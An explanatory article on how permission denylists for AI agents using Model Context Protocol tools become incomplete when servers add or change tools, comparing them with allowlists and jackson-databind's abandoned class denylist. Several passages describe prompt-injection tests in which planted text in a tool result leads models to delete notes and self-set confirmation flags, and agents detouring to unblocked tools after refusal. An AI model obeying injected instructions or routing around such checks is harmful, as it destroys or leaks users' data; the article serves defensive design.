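# How denylists for AI agents fail when tools are added, servers are updated or safe actions are combined

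## What a denylist is and how an agent's tool calls are checked

A denylist is a set of rules naming things that a system blocks. If no rule matches, the system applies a default, which in the most familiar cases is to let the thing through. Email providers keep denylists of spam senders, browsers keep lists of fraudulent websites, and network administrators block known hostile addresses. An allowlist instead names what may pass without further checks. Many programmers still call the two lists blacklists and whitelists. In software for AI agents, the entries on a denylist are actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

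An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it supplies tools, which are functions the model can request by name, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. When the model's output contains such a request, known as a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. The model then writes another request or a final answer. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times on one task, often with nobody watching the individual steps.

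A denylist is possible because the model cannot access the disk or the mailbox directly. Every tool call passes through ordinary software, which can block it.

### Hosts, servers and tool definitions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to find and call tools on separate servers. The open-source project behind MCP released the current revision of the specification on July 28, 2026, when it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next revision is due on March 30, 2027, according to the project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

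The host is the application a person works in, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. It runs the model, applies the permission rules and forwards tool calls to servers, which may run on the same machine or remotely. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent. Under this design, a server should receive only the information it needs, without access to the whole conversation or to what other servers do. Only the host can therefore check everything the agent does.

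To find out what a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which specifies a call's required and optional parameters. It can also contain annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The specification's example is a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and a schema that requires one piece of text, the location. The host passes the definitions to the model. If the model picks this tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York", and the server returns the weather.

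In earlier revisions, the client and server began with a handshake. The July revision removed the handshake and protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. When a request is sent over the web, a header also contains the tool's name, so a company can check calls at a gateway between the host and server as well as in the host itself.

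Two features of this exchange matter to anyone writing rules: the list of tools may change over time, and a definition is only the server operator's description of a tool. When the list changes, a server can notify subscribed clients, which can then fetch it again. The tool's code stays on the server, and the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

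### Why calls need checking

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The model cannot reliably tell these instructions from its user's, and may follow them.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a server that kept a few notes in memory. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one of them, and the listing came back with an added instruction to delete a second note. They ran five low-cost models through four agent SDKs (kits for building agents), none of which requires approval before a call by default, and left those default settings in place. Four of the models together deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never deleted it in 240 runs. On the simplest version of the server, all 180 attempted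 deletions succeeded. Another version required a confirmation flag in the call, but the models often set the flag themselves. When the planted text did not mention the flag, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded.

These were cheap models, and stronger ones may well make the call less often. But once a model did, nothing reliably blocked the call, and a stronger model would do little to change that. Servers seldom supply the missing check. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation step (95% confidence interval 82 to 95%).

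An agent can do the same damage without an attacker. If it misreads the task and picks the wrong folder, it may call the same delete tool with the same arguments, and the server receives an identical message. An advantage of simple permission rules is that a rule blocking the deletion stops both the attack and the mistake, and nobody has to work out why the model made the request.

### The order of the rules

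Hosts that have permission rules generally check the deny rules before the allow rules. In an example from GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, the documentation for the coding agent Copilot CLI, the user has set one rule that allows all commands of the version-control program git and another that denies `git push`, the command that sends changes to a shared repository.

Suppose the model requests `git push`. The host checks the deny rules first, finds a match and refuses, so it never reaches the allow rule for git, which would also have matched. The command `git commit`, which only records a change locally, matches no deny rule, so the host checks the allow rules, finds the one for git and runs the command without asking the user. A command that installs new software matches neither kind of rule, so the host applies the default, which here is to ask the user.

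In Copilot CLI, a deny rule overrides even an option that allows every tool, as well as any approvals the user saved earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the first rule that matches, even if a later rule is more specific, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.

Hosts differ in what they check after the deny rules. Many have a third list, the "ask" list, of calls that need a person's confirmation. Claude Code checks this list before the allow list, while Docker's software, which runs agents under similar lists, checks it after. A call on both lists therefore needs confirmation in Claude Code but runs without it in Docker's software, so rules copied from one product to the other can have different effects.

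The sequence can also be longer, as in Anthropic's kit for developers, for which Anthropic describes six steps: hooks (scripts that the developer supplies), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function in the developer's own program. A hook can refuse a call, but its approval does not override a deny rule. Because the mode comes before the allow rules, an allowlist restricts nothing in the mode that bypasses permissions, where the host approves nearly every call that reaches that step. Deny rules still apply, and Anthropic directs developers to them if they want to use this mode but block particular tools.

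How much protection a denylist gives depends heavily on that last stage, the default. A host can run an unmatched call, ask a person about it or refuse it. If the host refuses it, a missing deny rule does little harm. If the host runs it, the denylist is the only check on the agent's use of the tool. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and SDKs and found that 32 run unmatched calls when they are ordinary MCP calls.

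Some hosts can apply a denylist even earlier by leaving a tool out of the set that the model receives, which avoids wasting turns on calls that would be refused. Copilot CLI has a separate option for this.

### What a rule can match

The simplest denylist rule blocks a tool by name. Tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that hosts prefix each tool name with an identifier for the server. It warns against using the name a server reports for itself, since two servers can report the same one. With these prefixes, a rule can cover a single tool or all of a server's tools.

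A wildcard lets one rule cover many tools. In Claude Code, the pattern `mcp__github__get_*` matches every tool from the "github" server whose name begins with `get_`. Rules can also apply only to calls with certain arguments. One rule in Docker's documentation blocks the shell tool, which runs system commands, only when the command begins with `sudo`, the usual way to run something as administrator. Other rules match file paths and can limit an agent to writing to a single file.

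In all these cases the host compares a pattern with the name and arguments of the call and does not check the call's effect. In an example from Anthropic, a deny rule on editing a folder of secrets blocks Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands that write to files. A script that the agent runs can still open the files itself and write to them. The change on disk would be the same, but the rule does not match because the call has a different form. For a barrier that holds regardless of form, Anthropic refers developers to a sandbox, in which the operating system enforces the limits.

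Matching on form still has advantages over having a second language model review each call for its likely effects. The comparison is fast, it always gives the same answer for the same call, and the wording of a malicious email cannot change that answer.

### A small configuration and its complete denylist

For example, a small software team has connected an agent to three MCP servers. One gives access to the team's files and another to its mailbox. The third belongs to an issue tracker, a website where users report bugs. The team's project there is public, so anyone can read what is posted. Together the servers offer seven tools, each with a different name, so the team's rules can refer to a tool by name alone, without specifying its server.

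| Server | Tool | What a call does | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | `list_files` | Returns the names of files in a folder | None |
| Files | `read_file` | Returns the contents of a file | None |
| Files | `delete_file` | Removes a file permanently | Deny |
| Mail | `read_inbox` | Returns the messages received | None |
| Mail | `send_mail` | Sends a message to any address | Deny |
| Tracker | `list_issues` | Returns the issues on the public project | None |
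| Tracker | `create_issue` | Posts a new issue on the public project | None |

The denylist has two entries, `delete_file` and `send_mail`. There are no allow rules, and unlisted calls run by default. When the model requests `read_file`, the host finds no matching deny or allow rule, so it applies the default and forwards the call to the files server. When the model requests `delete_file`, the host refuses, and the files server never receives the call.

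A denylist is complete at a given time if it blocks every available call that would be harmful by itself. A call is harmful by itself if it would cause harm as the only call the agent made, in a fresh session with nothing in the agent's context beyond an innocent request from the user.

By that standard, both entries belong on the list. A single `delete_file` call can destroy the only copy of a document, and a single `send_mail` call sends an email in the team's name that the team cannot take back. The recipient may act on it, for example by cancelling an order.

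Of the five permitted tools, `list_files` and `read_file` return text to the agent and change nothing on the disk. Even a file full of passwords does no harm in the agent's context unless a later call sends it elsewhere. (If another company hosts the model, that company receives the text, but the team accepted this when it chose the host.) `read_inbox` and `list_issues` also only return text, but strangers write emails and bug reports, so either tool can bring in an injected instruction. The instruction has no effect on the team's data until the agent makes another call.

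The remaining tool, `create_issue`, is the only permitted one that changes anything outside the agent. In a fresh session the agent has nothing private to post, so the worst it can do with one call is publish a silly or offensive bug report, which a team member then removes. A team that cares a great deal about its public image might reasonably block this tool too. If harm means a loss that the team cannot easily undo, `create_issue` stays off the denylist, and the list is complete on the day the team writes it. The list also causes little disruption, since the agent can read, search and report bugs without interrupting anyone.

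This protection can later fail in three ways, even if the list doesn't change. The operator of the files server might add a tool that no rule covers, such as `share_file`, which publishes a file through an open link. An update to the same server might keep the name `read_file` but change the code behind it, so that each call also sends a copy of the file to an outside address. Or, with no change to the tools, the agent might read a confidential file with `read_file` and paste its contents into a public bug report with `create_issue`.

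## Why a complete denylist becomes incomplete

The small team's denylist was complete on the day the team wrote it. Even if nobody edits the list, it can become incomplete when the calls available to the agent change. The team controls only the rules, while the operators of the three servers decide which tools exist and what they do. Basic set notation shows when a denylist becomes incomplete, and why an allowlist handles new tools but not changed ones.

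### The argument in sets

A call is a request to one tool on one server with particular arguments. Let H(t) be the set of calls that are available at time t and harmful by themselves, so deleting the only copy of a contract is in H(t), but deleting an empty test file is not. Let D be the set of calls that the deny rules match, including calls to tools that no server offers yet. D therefore changes only when someone edits the rules.

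The list is complete at time t if every call in H(t) is also in D. The harmful calls it lets through are those in H(t) but not in D, written H(t) \ D. Including harmless calls in D doesn't weaken security. For example, the team's rule on `delete_file` also blocks the deletion of the empty test file, which is a nuisance but doesn't let any harmful calls through.

At the start, every call in H(0) is a call to `delete_file` or `send_mail`. D contains all calls to those two tools, so H(0) \ D is empty. Then the operator of the files server adds `share_file`, and H(1) also contains the calls that would publish a confidential file. No rule matches these calls, so they are in H(1) \ D and run by default in the team's configuration. The old rules still block deletions and emails, so the team has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

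The update that makes `read_file` leak files opens a gap without any new name. Calls that were outside H(t) move into it, and they are still outside D. (A harmful combination can consist entirely of calls outside H(t), so it can happen even while the list is complete.)

Removing a tool never makes a complete denylist incomplete, because H(t) shrinks or stays the same. At worst, a leftover rule matches nothing. Adding or changing a tool can open a gap, which stays open until someone edits the rules or the operator removes the tool or changes it back.

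Suppose the team had instead written an allowlist naming the five tools it considers safe, and had set the host to refuse everything else. Let A be the set of calls that the allow rules match. The harmful calls that run are those in both H(t) and A. When a new tool such as `share_file` appears, its harmful calls enter H(t) but not A, so the host refuses them. But the team approved `read_file`, so its calls are in A, and when an update makes them harmful, the allowlist lets them through just as the denylist does.

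The advantage with new tools also depends on how the team writes its allow rules. A rule that names an exact tool cannot match a new one, but a wildcard rule can, such as one that permits every tool on the files server. With that rule, A already contains calls to tools the operator hasn't built yet, so the agent can call `share_file` as soon as it is added.

An allowlist more often makes the opposite mistake of blocking a safe tool. If the operator adds a harmless `search_files` tool, the team with the denylist can use it immediately, while the team with the allowlist has to wait until someone reviews it. This delay is a real drawback, and it may be a large one for an agent that needs many changing tools. But blocking a safe tool is usually less harmful than allowing a dangerous action, because adding a rule restores the search tool, while nothing can make a confidential file private again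 after strangers have downloaded it.

### How quickly gaps accumulate

Most new tools are probably harmless, so a denylist might still be complete after a few are added. A short calculation gives the chance that it is still complete after many additions.

Call a tool harmful if at least one call to it is harmful by itself. Suppose each new tool is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and the existing rules already block a fraction q of the harmful ones. A new tool opens a gap only if it is harmful and the rules miss it, which has probability p(1 − q). It therefore leaves the list complete with probability 1 − p(1 − q). For n new tools these probabilities multiply, so the list is still complete with probability

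(1 − p(1 − q))^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, this gives 0.95^20, or 36%, if the rules catch none of the harmful tools, and 0.975^20, or 60%, if they catch half. The table shows how the result changes with the number of additions when p is 0.05.

| New tools (n) | Still complete, q = 0 | Still complete, q = 0.5 | Still complete, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 90% |
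| 50 | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |

Researchers have measured how often servers change, but the 5% and the values of q are illustrative assumptions. The right value of p depends on how broadly a team defines harm.

A wildcard rule can catch a tool that did not exist when the team wrote it. If the team had blocked every tool whose name begins with `delete_`, the rule would also have blocked a later `delete_folder`. It would have missed `remove_folder`, which does the same thing, and `share_file`, which does a kind of damage the team had not thought about. So q depends partly on how consistently other people name their tools. At q = 0, the list is more likely than not to be incomplete after 14 additions. Catching half of the harmful tools (q = 0.5) raises that number to 28, but the probability that the list is complete still falls towards zero as more tools are added.

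The assumption of independence is doubtful, since operators often add related tools together. Suppose all 20 tools arrive in one batch, which is either entirely harmful, with probability 5%, or entirely harmless. With q = 0, the list stays complete with probability 95% instead of 36%, but if the batch is harmful, the list has 20 gaps at once. The average number of gaps is one with or without independence. For a given p, clustering makes the list less likely to become incomplete but leaves more gaps when it does.

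The formula also assumes that nobody updates the list. If the team regularly reviews the tools and adds any missing rules, n counts only the additions since the last review. A review after every five additions would find the list still complete 77% of the time at q = 0. This is the best argument for a denylist on servers that seldom change. With few additions and regular reviews, the list is complete most of the time, and the agent never has to wait for permission to do something harmless. The remaining risk is that a harmful tool becomes available before the next review adds a rule to cover it.

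A gap in the denylist does no damage until the agent makes a harmful call. The formula gives the probability that the list is complete. The probability of harm is lower than the probability of a gap, by an amount that depends on the model and on what it reads.

Under the same assumptions, an allowlist that names tools exactly has no gaps from additions, whatever the value of n. But it also blocks an average of 19 harmless new tools for every harmful one, so a person has to review about 20 tools to refuse one. A reviewer who has just approved a dozen tools in a row may not look closely at the next one.

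### Earlier arguments for listing what is allowed

Computer scientists argued against denylists long before AI agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for computers shared by several people. One principle, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit E. Glaser with suggesting in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Under this principle, a program has no access unless a rule grants it.

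Their first reason was that designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought, and it is safer if nobody can reach those objects by default. The small team gave `share_file` no thought at all because it did not exist yet. The second reason was that errors are easier to notice in a system that grants permission. Such an error tends to block something that should be allowed, and a user who cannot get on with their work soon complains. In a system that excludes things, an error tends to allow something that should be refused, and nobody may notice in normal use.

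Users tend to correct an allowlist that is too narrow, because the agent's task fails when an entry is missing. A missing denylist entry is harder to notice because the task still succeeds, perhaps more smoothly than it would have with the rule in place. The gap can therefore remain until something goes wrong or someone audits the list.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that it is hard to prove a system prevents every unauthorised use, because one has to show that its designers anticipated every possible threat. A team checking whether its denylist is complete has a version of this problem, since it has to consider every tool the agent can reach, whereas to check an allowlist it only has to consider the tools on the list.

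Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their eight design principles as absolute rules. They thought a design that breaks one needs careful review but may turn out to be acceptable. One of the principles requires protection to be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly, and a short denylist has an advantage here. If an allowlist keeps interrupting useful work, people may switch it off or add a wildcard that permits everything.

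Thirty years later, Marcus Ranum (2005) made the same case much more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. His list starts with "Default Permit", the policy of allowing whatever no rule forbids. His main example is the early firewall, a device that filters traffic between a network and the internet. Network managers blocked three incoming services they knew to be risky and let everything else in. Ranum described the result as an arms race in which, whenever someone found a weakness in another service, the managers had to decide whether to block that one too, ideally before an attacker used it.

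Next on his list is "Enumerating Badness", which means keeping a list of everything known to be dangerous. He wrote that this was feasible when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and he reported industry estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer and thought it was plainly easier to keep track of those.

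Ranum anticipated the objection that a large company cannot know every program it depends on. He replied, rather harshly, that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the company's technology is doing cannot plan for capacity or disasters either. He had tried listing what to allow, instead of trying to recognise attacks, himself. For a bank's website, he persuaded his client to list the correctly formed addresses that visitors could request and to divert all other traffic to a locked-down server. He wrote that the site had held up well.

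Ranum's comparison of 75,000 with 30 does not apply directly to agents that use MCP tools. Only two of the small team's seven tools are on its denylist, and if 5% of new tools are harmful, harmless ones outnumber them by 19 to one, so the denylist is the shorter list to write. His point about upkeep applies better. People who bought antivirus software paid a company every year to keep the list of viruses current. The small team has no such supplier, so its list becomes outdated unless somebody on the team remembers to check what the servers now offer.

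Ranum's numbers apply more directly to an agent that can run system commands, because several commands can often achieve the same result. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 command denylists that programmers had written for coding agents. Depending on the file operation, 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that could perform it. Those lists were incomplete from the start, measured against the commands on a standard Linux system, so the study shows how hard it is to list every dangerous command, but not how fast a good list becomes outdated.

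Incomplete denylists are common enough to have their own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of typical software and hardware mistakes that the American non-profit MITRE publishes. The entry, *CWE-184*, dates from 2006, and MITRE renamed it from "Incomplete Blacklist" to "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs" in 2020. It covers any protection that relies on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. According to MITRE, developers often list only the best-known bad inputs, sometimes as a quick fix instead of repairing the underlying fault. The examples include a mail program that blocked some dangerous file types but missed another, and a more recent flaw in a platform for AI agents.

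MITRE advises against relying on denylists alone and recommends combining them with lists of acceptable inputs. It also says denylists can help detect suspicious activity, which is a good reason to keep some deny rules for an agent even when an allowlist provides most of the protection. If an agent assigned to summarise bug reports requests `delete_file`, the attempt suggests that it has read something malicious or badly misunderstood its task, and a person should probably review the session.

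### The blocked classes of jackson-databind

The history of jackson-databind, a widely used Java library, shows what maintaining a denylist involves when other people supply the things on it. The library converts JSON, a text format for data, into Java objects. Every object belongs to a class, which determines what data it holds and what code it can run. The program normally chooses the class, but an optional feature called "default typing" lets the JSON text specify it.

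That feature is dangerous if strangers can send the text. Some classes do something harmful when the library creates an object and fills in its values, and an attacker only needs to name one of them in the text. Security researchers call these gadget classes. They can come from any other library a program includes, just as an agent's tools can come from any server its user has connected. The maintainers of jackson-databind do not write those libraries and cannot know which ones a program uses.

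The problem was reported in 2017 and listed as CVE-2017-7525 in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The maintainers responded with a denylist. Their original patch, a copy of which is kept by the Linux distribution CentOS, made the library refuse to create objects of a set of classes that a code comment called well-known "nasty classes".

On August 17, 2017, the project's maintainer, cowtowncoder on GitHub, opened a new issue, *Block more JDK types from polymorphic deserialization* (2017), because people had reported more classes since the first set. The maintainer expected the list to move eventually into a separate module, so that updates could come out faster and cover more versions. When a denylist is part of a library, each addition protects only the programs whose developers install the new release.

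People kept reporting new gadget classes, and each usually got its own CVE number. Launchpad's *CVE 2019-14893*, for example, concerns one gadget from the Xalan library, which the jackson-databind maintainers dealt with in version 2.9.10. IBM's *Polymorphic deserialization with jackson-databind in the XOM*, a page of product documentation, counts nearly 30 CVE entries that followed from the first one. It adds that the version IBM uses blocks all known gadget classes, but that people may find new ones. According to the Jackson project, the denylist contained about 90 classes from 30 to 40 libraries by version 2.9.10.6.

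Most users were in less danger than the number of reports suggests. A program was exposed only if it accepted JSON from untrusted senders, enabled default typing or an equivalent setting, included a library with a gadget class, and used version 2.9 or earlier. The Jackson project points out that the attacks do not work against the default configuration. The maintainers accepted the reports anyway because the documentation had not warned developers that the feature was risky.

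Some of the gadget classes had probably been in their libraries before 2017 and were only discovered later, in which case the first list was incomplete from the beginning. In the notation above, those classes were already in H(0). It made little difference to the maintainers whether a class was new or newly discovered, since each one meant another report, another entry and another release. A team with a denylist for its agent could easily have the same experience if it discovers that a tool it has permitted for months can do more than its description suggests.

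The maintainers eventually gave up on the approach. In a proposal for a replacement, *Add abstraction PolymorphicTypeValidator*, cowtowncoder wrote that the set of potentially dangerous classes is unbounded and that blocking them one at a time would not work in the long term. Jackson 2.10 introduced a safer form of default typing in which the developer lists the classes that the text may name. The project also deprecated the old methods, meaning that developers should stop using them, and planned to remove them in version 3.0.

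This moved the job of making the list from a library's maintainers to the developers of each program that uses it. Maintainers cannot foresee every dangerous class that someone might combine with their code, but a program's developer usually knows which classes it is supposed to receive. Similarly, a team can say which tools an agent needs for its current work, even if it cannot predict what a server's operator will add next year.

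The maintainers then stopped extending the old list in stages. From September 15, 2020, they added a class only if it was part of Java itself, in version 8 or later, or of a public library that at least 20 others depended on. The last planned update to the 2.9 series came out on January 6, 2021. After that, they considered only exceptional cases, and over the year they raised the threshold for these from 200 dependent libraries to 2,000. They stopped accepting reports of classes to add after December 31, 2021. They explained that extending the list had come to take more effort than it was worth. Anyone still using version 2.9 with the risky setting would have to rely on a list that was no longer updated.

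Moving to an allowlist did not remove every problem. Soon after the change, Joe B (2019), in *It would be good if BasicPolymorphicTypeValidator blocked Object and Serializable by default*, pointed out that a developer could still write an allow rule broad enough to permit every class. Every Java class is a subtype of `Object`, so a rule that allows all subtypes of `Object` excludes nothing. Joe B conceded that the library could not completely prevent such rules, but wanted it to reject the most obvious ones.

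In 2026 a more serious fault came to light in the allowlist check itself. The library checked only part of what the text requested, so under certain conditions it created objects of classes that the developer had not allowed. GitLab's advisory distinguishes this fault from the earlier vulnerabilities because it bypassed the check and did not depend on a missing denylist entry. Versions 2.18.8, 2.21.4 and 3.1.4 contain the fix, according to *CVE-2026-54512* in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. That one fix covered every class, whereas the old denylist had needed a new entry for each class that someone found.

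## How new tools reach an agent without matching any rule

Like the maintainers of jackson-databind, a team with a denylist for its agent has to keep up with what other people supply. After the team writes its rules, the operator of a connected server can add a tool, or somebody can connect another server. A new release of the host may include an extra built-in tool, and some servers reveal part of their tools only after a session starts. All of this can happen without anyone opening the rules file.

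### When a server changes its list

Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) sets out how a server tells subscribed clients that its tools have changed. For the small team's files server, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to true. This opens a stream that stays open for later messages.
2. The server acknowledges the request and states which kinds of notification it will send.
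3. The operator adds a tool, and the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed` on the stream.
4. The client sends a new `tools/list` request.
5. The server returns its current tool definitions, including the new one, and the host passes them to the model.

The notification doesn't name the new tool or describe the change. To identify what is new, a host has to compare the old and new tool lists, which the specification does not require it to do.

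Servers don't have to send the notification either, since the specification only recommends it. Without it, the client discovers a new tool the next time it fetches the list. Every list includes a `ttlMs` value, a hint about how long the client can treat its copy as fresh. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) uses five minutes, after which the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. The operator can still add a tool during that time.

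The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users which tools the model can see and ask them to confirm operations. But it has no separate procedure for a tool that wasn't on the previous list, so a host may hold the tool back until someone reviews it or give it to the model immediately.

The code editor Zed reloads a server's tool list automatically. Sørnes and Zubiaga added this in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, so users no longer have to restart a server to get its new tools. The change also removes an occasion when a user might have looked at the list. Zed asks before ordinary MCP calls by default, so a person still has a chance to notice a new tool. In a host that runs calls that match no rule, the user may not learn of a new tool until after it has run.

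### New servers, new releases and tools that load on demand

Connecting a server usually adds several tools at once. Afsar (2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*) drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and got 195 of them to start. Those 195 offered 2,766 tools, with a median of eight per server and a maximum of 300. A typical new server would more than double the small team's seven tools. In a company, an administrator might connect a server for everyone, including people who wrote their deny rules months earlier and don't know about the change.

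Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the registry on July 14, 2026, and 24,135 on August 22, a net increase of about 195 a day.

An update to the host can have the same effect without any new server. Copilot CLI users can limit the tools the model receives with `--excluded-tools`, which removes only the tools they name, or `--available-tools`, which keeps only the tools they name. In GitHub's example, a user running benchmarks excludes `web_fetch` and `web_search` to keep the agent from searching the web. If a later release added a third web tool, the same command would leave it available, whereas `--available-tools` would keep it out until the user added its name. If a user supplies both options, Copilot CLI applies only the allowlist.

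Some servers hold back most of their tools at first, because every tool definition takes up space in the model's context. A contributor to a forum thread for the code editor Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, describes several ways of doing this. A server may start with a single tool that lists its capabilities and register the rest once the user or agent opts in. It may offer only a login tool until the user logs in, or wait until it detects the type of project that is open and add tools for it.

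This makes a denylist hard to write, even for a careful person. When they connect such a server and read its tool list, they see one harmless tool and no other names to write rules about.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol forbids a server's tool list from differing between connections or changing as a side effect of other requests on the connection, both of which earlier revisions allowed. The list may still depend on the credentials sent with the request, so two people can receive different lists from the same server. If an employee with few privileges writes the deny rules and an administrator reuses them, the administrator's agent may have tools that the employee never saw.

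### A replacement that no rule matches

Suppose the operator of the small team's files server adds a tool called `replace_file`, which takes a path and new text and overwrites the file's contents. The client receives the notification and fetches the list, which now has four tools instead of three. The host passes all four definitions to the model.

A member of the team then asks the agent to draft this year's contract with a supplier, based on last year's. The agent reads the old contract, writes the new one and saves it with `replace_file`, but mistakenly gives the path of the old file. Neither of the team's two deny rules matches the call, so the host forwards it. If nobody has a backup, last year's text is lost, just as if the agent had deleted the file.

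The loss may even take longer to discover than a deletion, because the file still has its old name and contains something that looks like a contract.

The operator has done nothing unusual here, since many programs let users overwrite a file, and the team wasn't careless when it wrote the list. The team blocked `delete_file` to keep the agent from destroying documents, but the host could only enforce that rule by matching the tool's name. An agent that is refused one tool may also continue with another, which *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as one way of recovering from a failed operation.

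### What names fail to capture

If the host allows wildcards at both ends of a name, the team could block the broader pattern `*delete*`, which matches any tool with "delete" in its name. The table applies this pattern to some tools that a server might add.

| New tool | What a call does | Does `*delete*` match? |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_folder` | Removes a folder and its contents | Yes |
| `bulk_delete_messages` | Removes many messages at once | Yes |
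| `list_deleted_files` | Returns the names of files in the bin | Yes, though it is harmless |
| `undelete_file` | Restores a file from the bin | Yes, though it is harmless |
| `DeleteRecord` | Removes a database record | Only if the host ignores case |
| `remove_folder` | Removes a folder and its contents | No |
| `replace_file` | Overwrites a file | No |
| `execute_sql` | Runs any database command | No |

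The wildcard is an improvement over a rule for one exact name. Its false matches are a small nuisance, although blocking `undelete_file` removes the tool that would repair a mistake. Capitalization matters because the specification recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive. The specification's examples of valid names, `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list`, follow three different conventions.

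The team could add patterns for "remove", "replace" and other verbs. A measurement by Yao and colleagues suggests how well this would work. Their program searched source code for destructive tools. It flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete", "drop", "send" or "transfer", if the server marked it as destructive, if its description warned that the action was permanent, or if its code contained a confirmation step.

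In a check of the program on 40 randomly chosen repositories, language models listed all the tools and judged whether each was destructive. They found 1,519 tools, of which 319 were destructive. The program failed to find 131 of these because of how the code registered them. A host would not have this problem, since it receives the list of tools from the server. The program flagged only 54 (29%) of the 188 destructive tools it did find, even though its rules used more information than the tools' names.

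These numbers can replace the illustrative values in the earlier formula. If 21% of new tools are harmful (319 out of 1,519) and the rules catch 29% of those, the chance that a denylist is still complete after 20 additions is about 4%. This is probably too pessimistic, because destructive tools cluster in certain repositories and the language models labelled some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The study also describes existing tools, which may differ from the ones that operators add later. Still, the 5% assumed in the earlier table looks low.

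Tools with the same name may also do different things, so a team that has checked one server's `get_data` can't assume that another server's works the same way. In a survey of 10,831 MCP servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) counted 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, which it attributes to developers choosing generic names such as `read_file` and `get_data`.

Adding the server's name to the rule avoids this confusion, but the rule then fails if the server is connected under a different name. In Claude Code, a rule on `mcp__files__delete_file` applies to the server that the user registered as "files". If an administrator later connects the same server as "documents", its deletion tool becomes `mcp__documents__delete_file`, and the old rule no longer matches. The small team's rules refer only to the tool's name, so they would still match, but they would also block a `delete_file` tool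 on a server that holds only temporary files.

General-purpose tools are the hardest case. The `execute_sql` tool in the table comes from an example in the MCP specification, where it takes a region and a query. One query might count last month's orders and another might erase them, but both calls use the same tool name. A rule based on that name must either block useful queries along with harmful ones or let the agent do anything the database account can do. Tools that run code or call any web address present the same choice. GitHub warns that a shell command can do whatever the user's account can do, including make network requests, so the user who excluded the two web tools would also have to restrict the shell to cut the agent off from the web.

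A rule can examine the arguments, but then it has to recognise every harmful query by its text, and Chen and Lin's results on command denylists give little reason to expect success. A gateway between the host and the server may also not have easy access to the query's text. In the specification's example, the server marks the region for copying into a header, where a gateway can read it, but does not mark the query, so the gateway would have to read the request body to check the query.

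### Rules about effects

A team could instead write its rules about effects, so that the agent may not delete data, send messages or make payments, whatever the tool is called. Yao and colleagues classify tools this way in their study, calling a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Under this definition, `replace_file` and `delete_file` are both destructive. So is `execute_sql`, because it can run a harmful query, even if nearly all the queries people send only read data.

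A host cannot observe a call's effect before forwarding the call, so it needs a label for each tool. Somebody has to supply that label when the tool appears.

The company that makes the host can do this for built-in tools. Copilot CLI groups its tools into kinds, and a user can block all file-writing operations with the single rule `--deny-tool=write`. If GitHub adds another editing tool and assigns it to that kind, the rule covers it without any change. This works because the people who add the tools also maintain the categories. The shell is a separate kind, which a user has to restrict as well.

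MCP tools have no such arrangement, because one organisation runs the server and another makes the host. The team could classify each new tool itself. It knows best which losses would matter, but usually has little to go on except the server's description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% of tools had descriptions that did not match their code. A mismatch may be harmless, and 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.30% of the cases. But 35% of servers had one or more such tools, so a team that connects several servers and relies on their descriptions will probably misjudge at least one tool.

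A language model could do the first round of sorting. In Yao and colleagues' study, two models from different companies agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases. Two people then labelled a sample of 60 tools and reached a firm view on 56. The models' label matched theirs for 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models were too cautious, which is the better way to err: they labelled an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless. However, these models could read the source code, and a host connected to somebody else's remote server normally can't.

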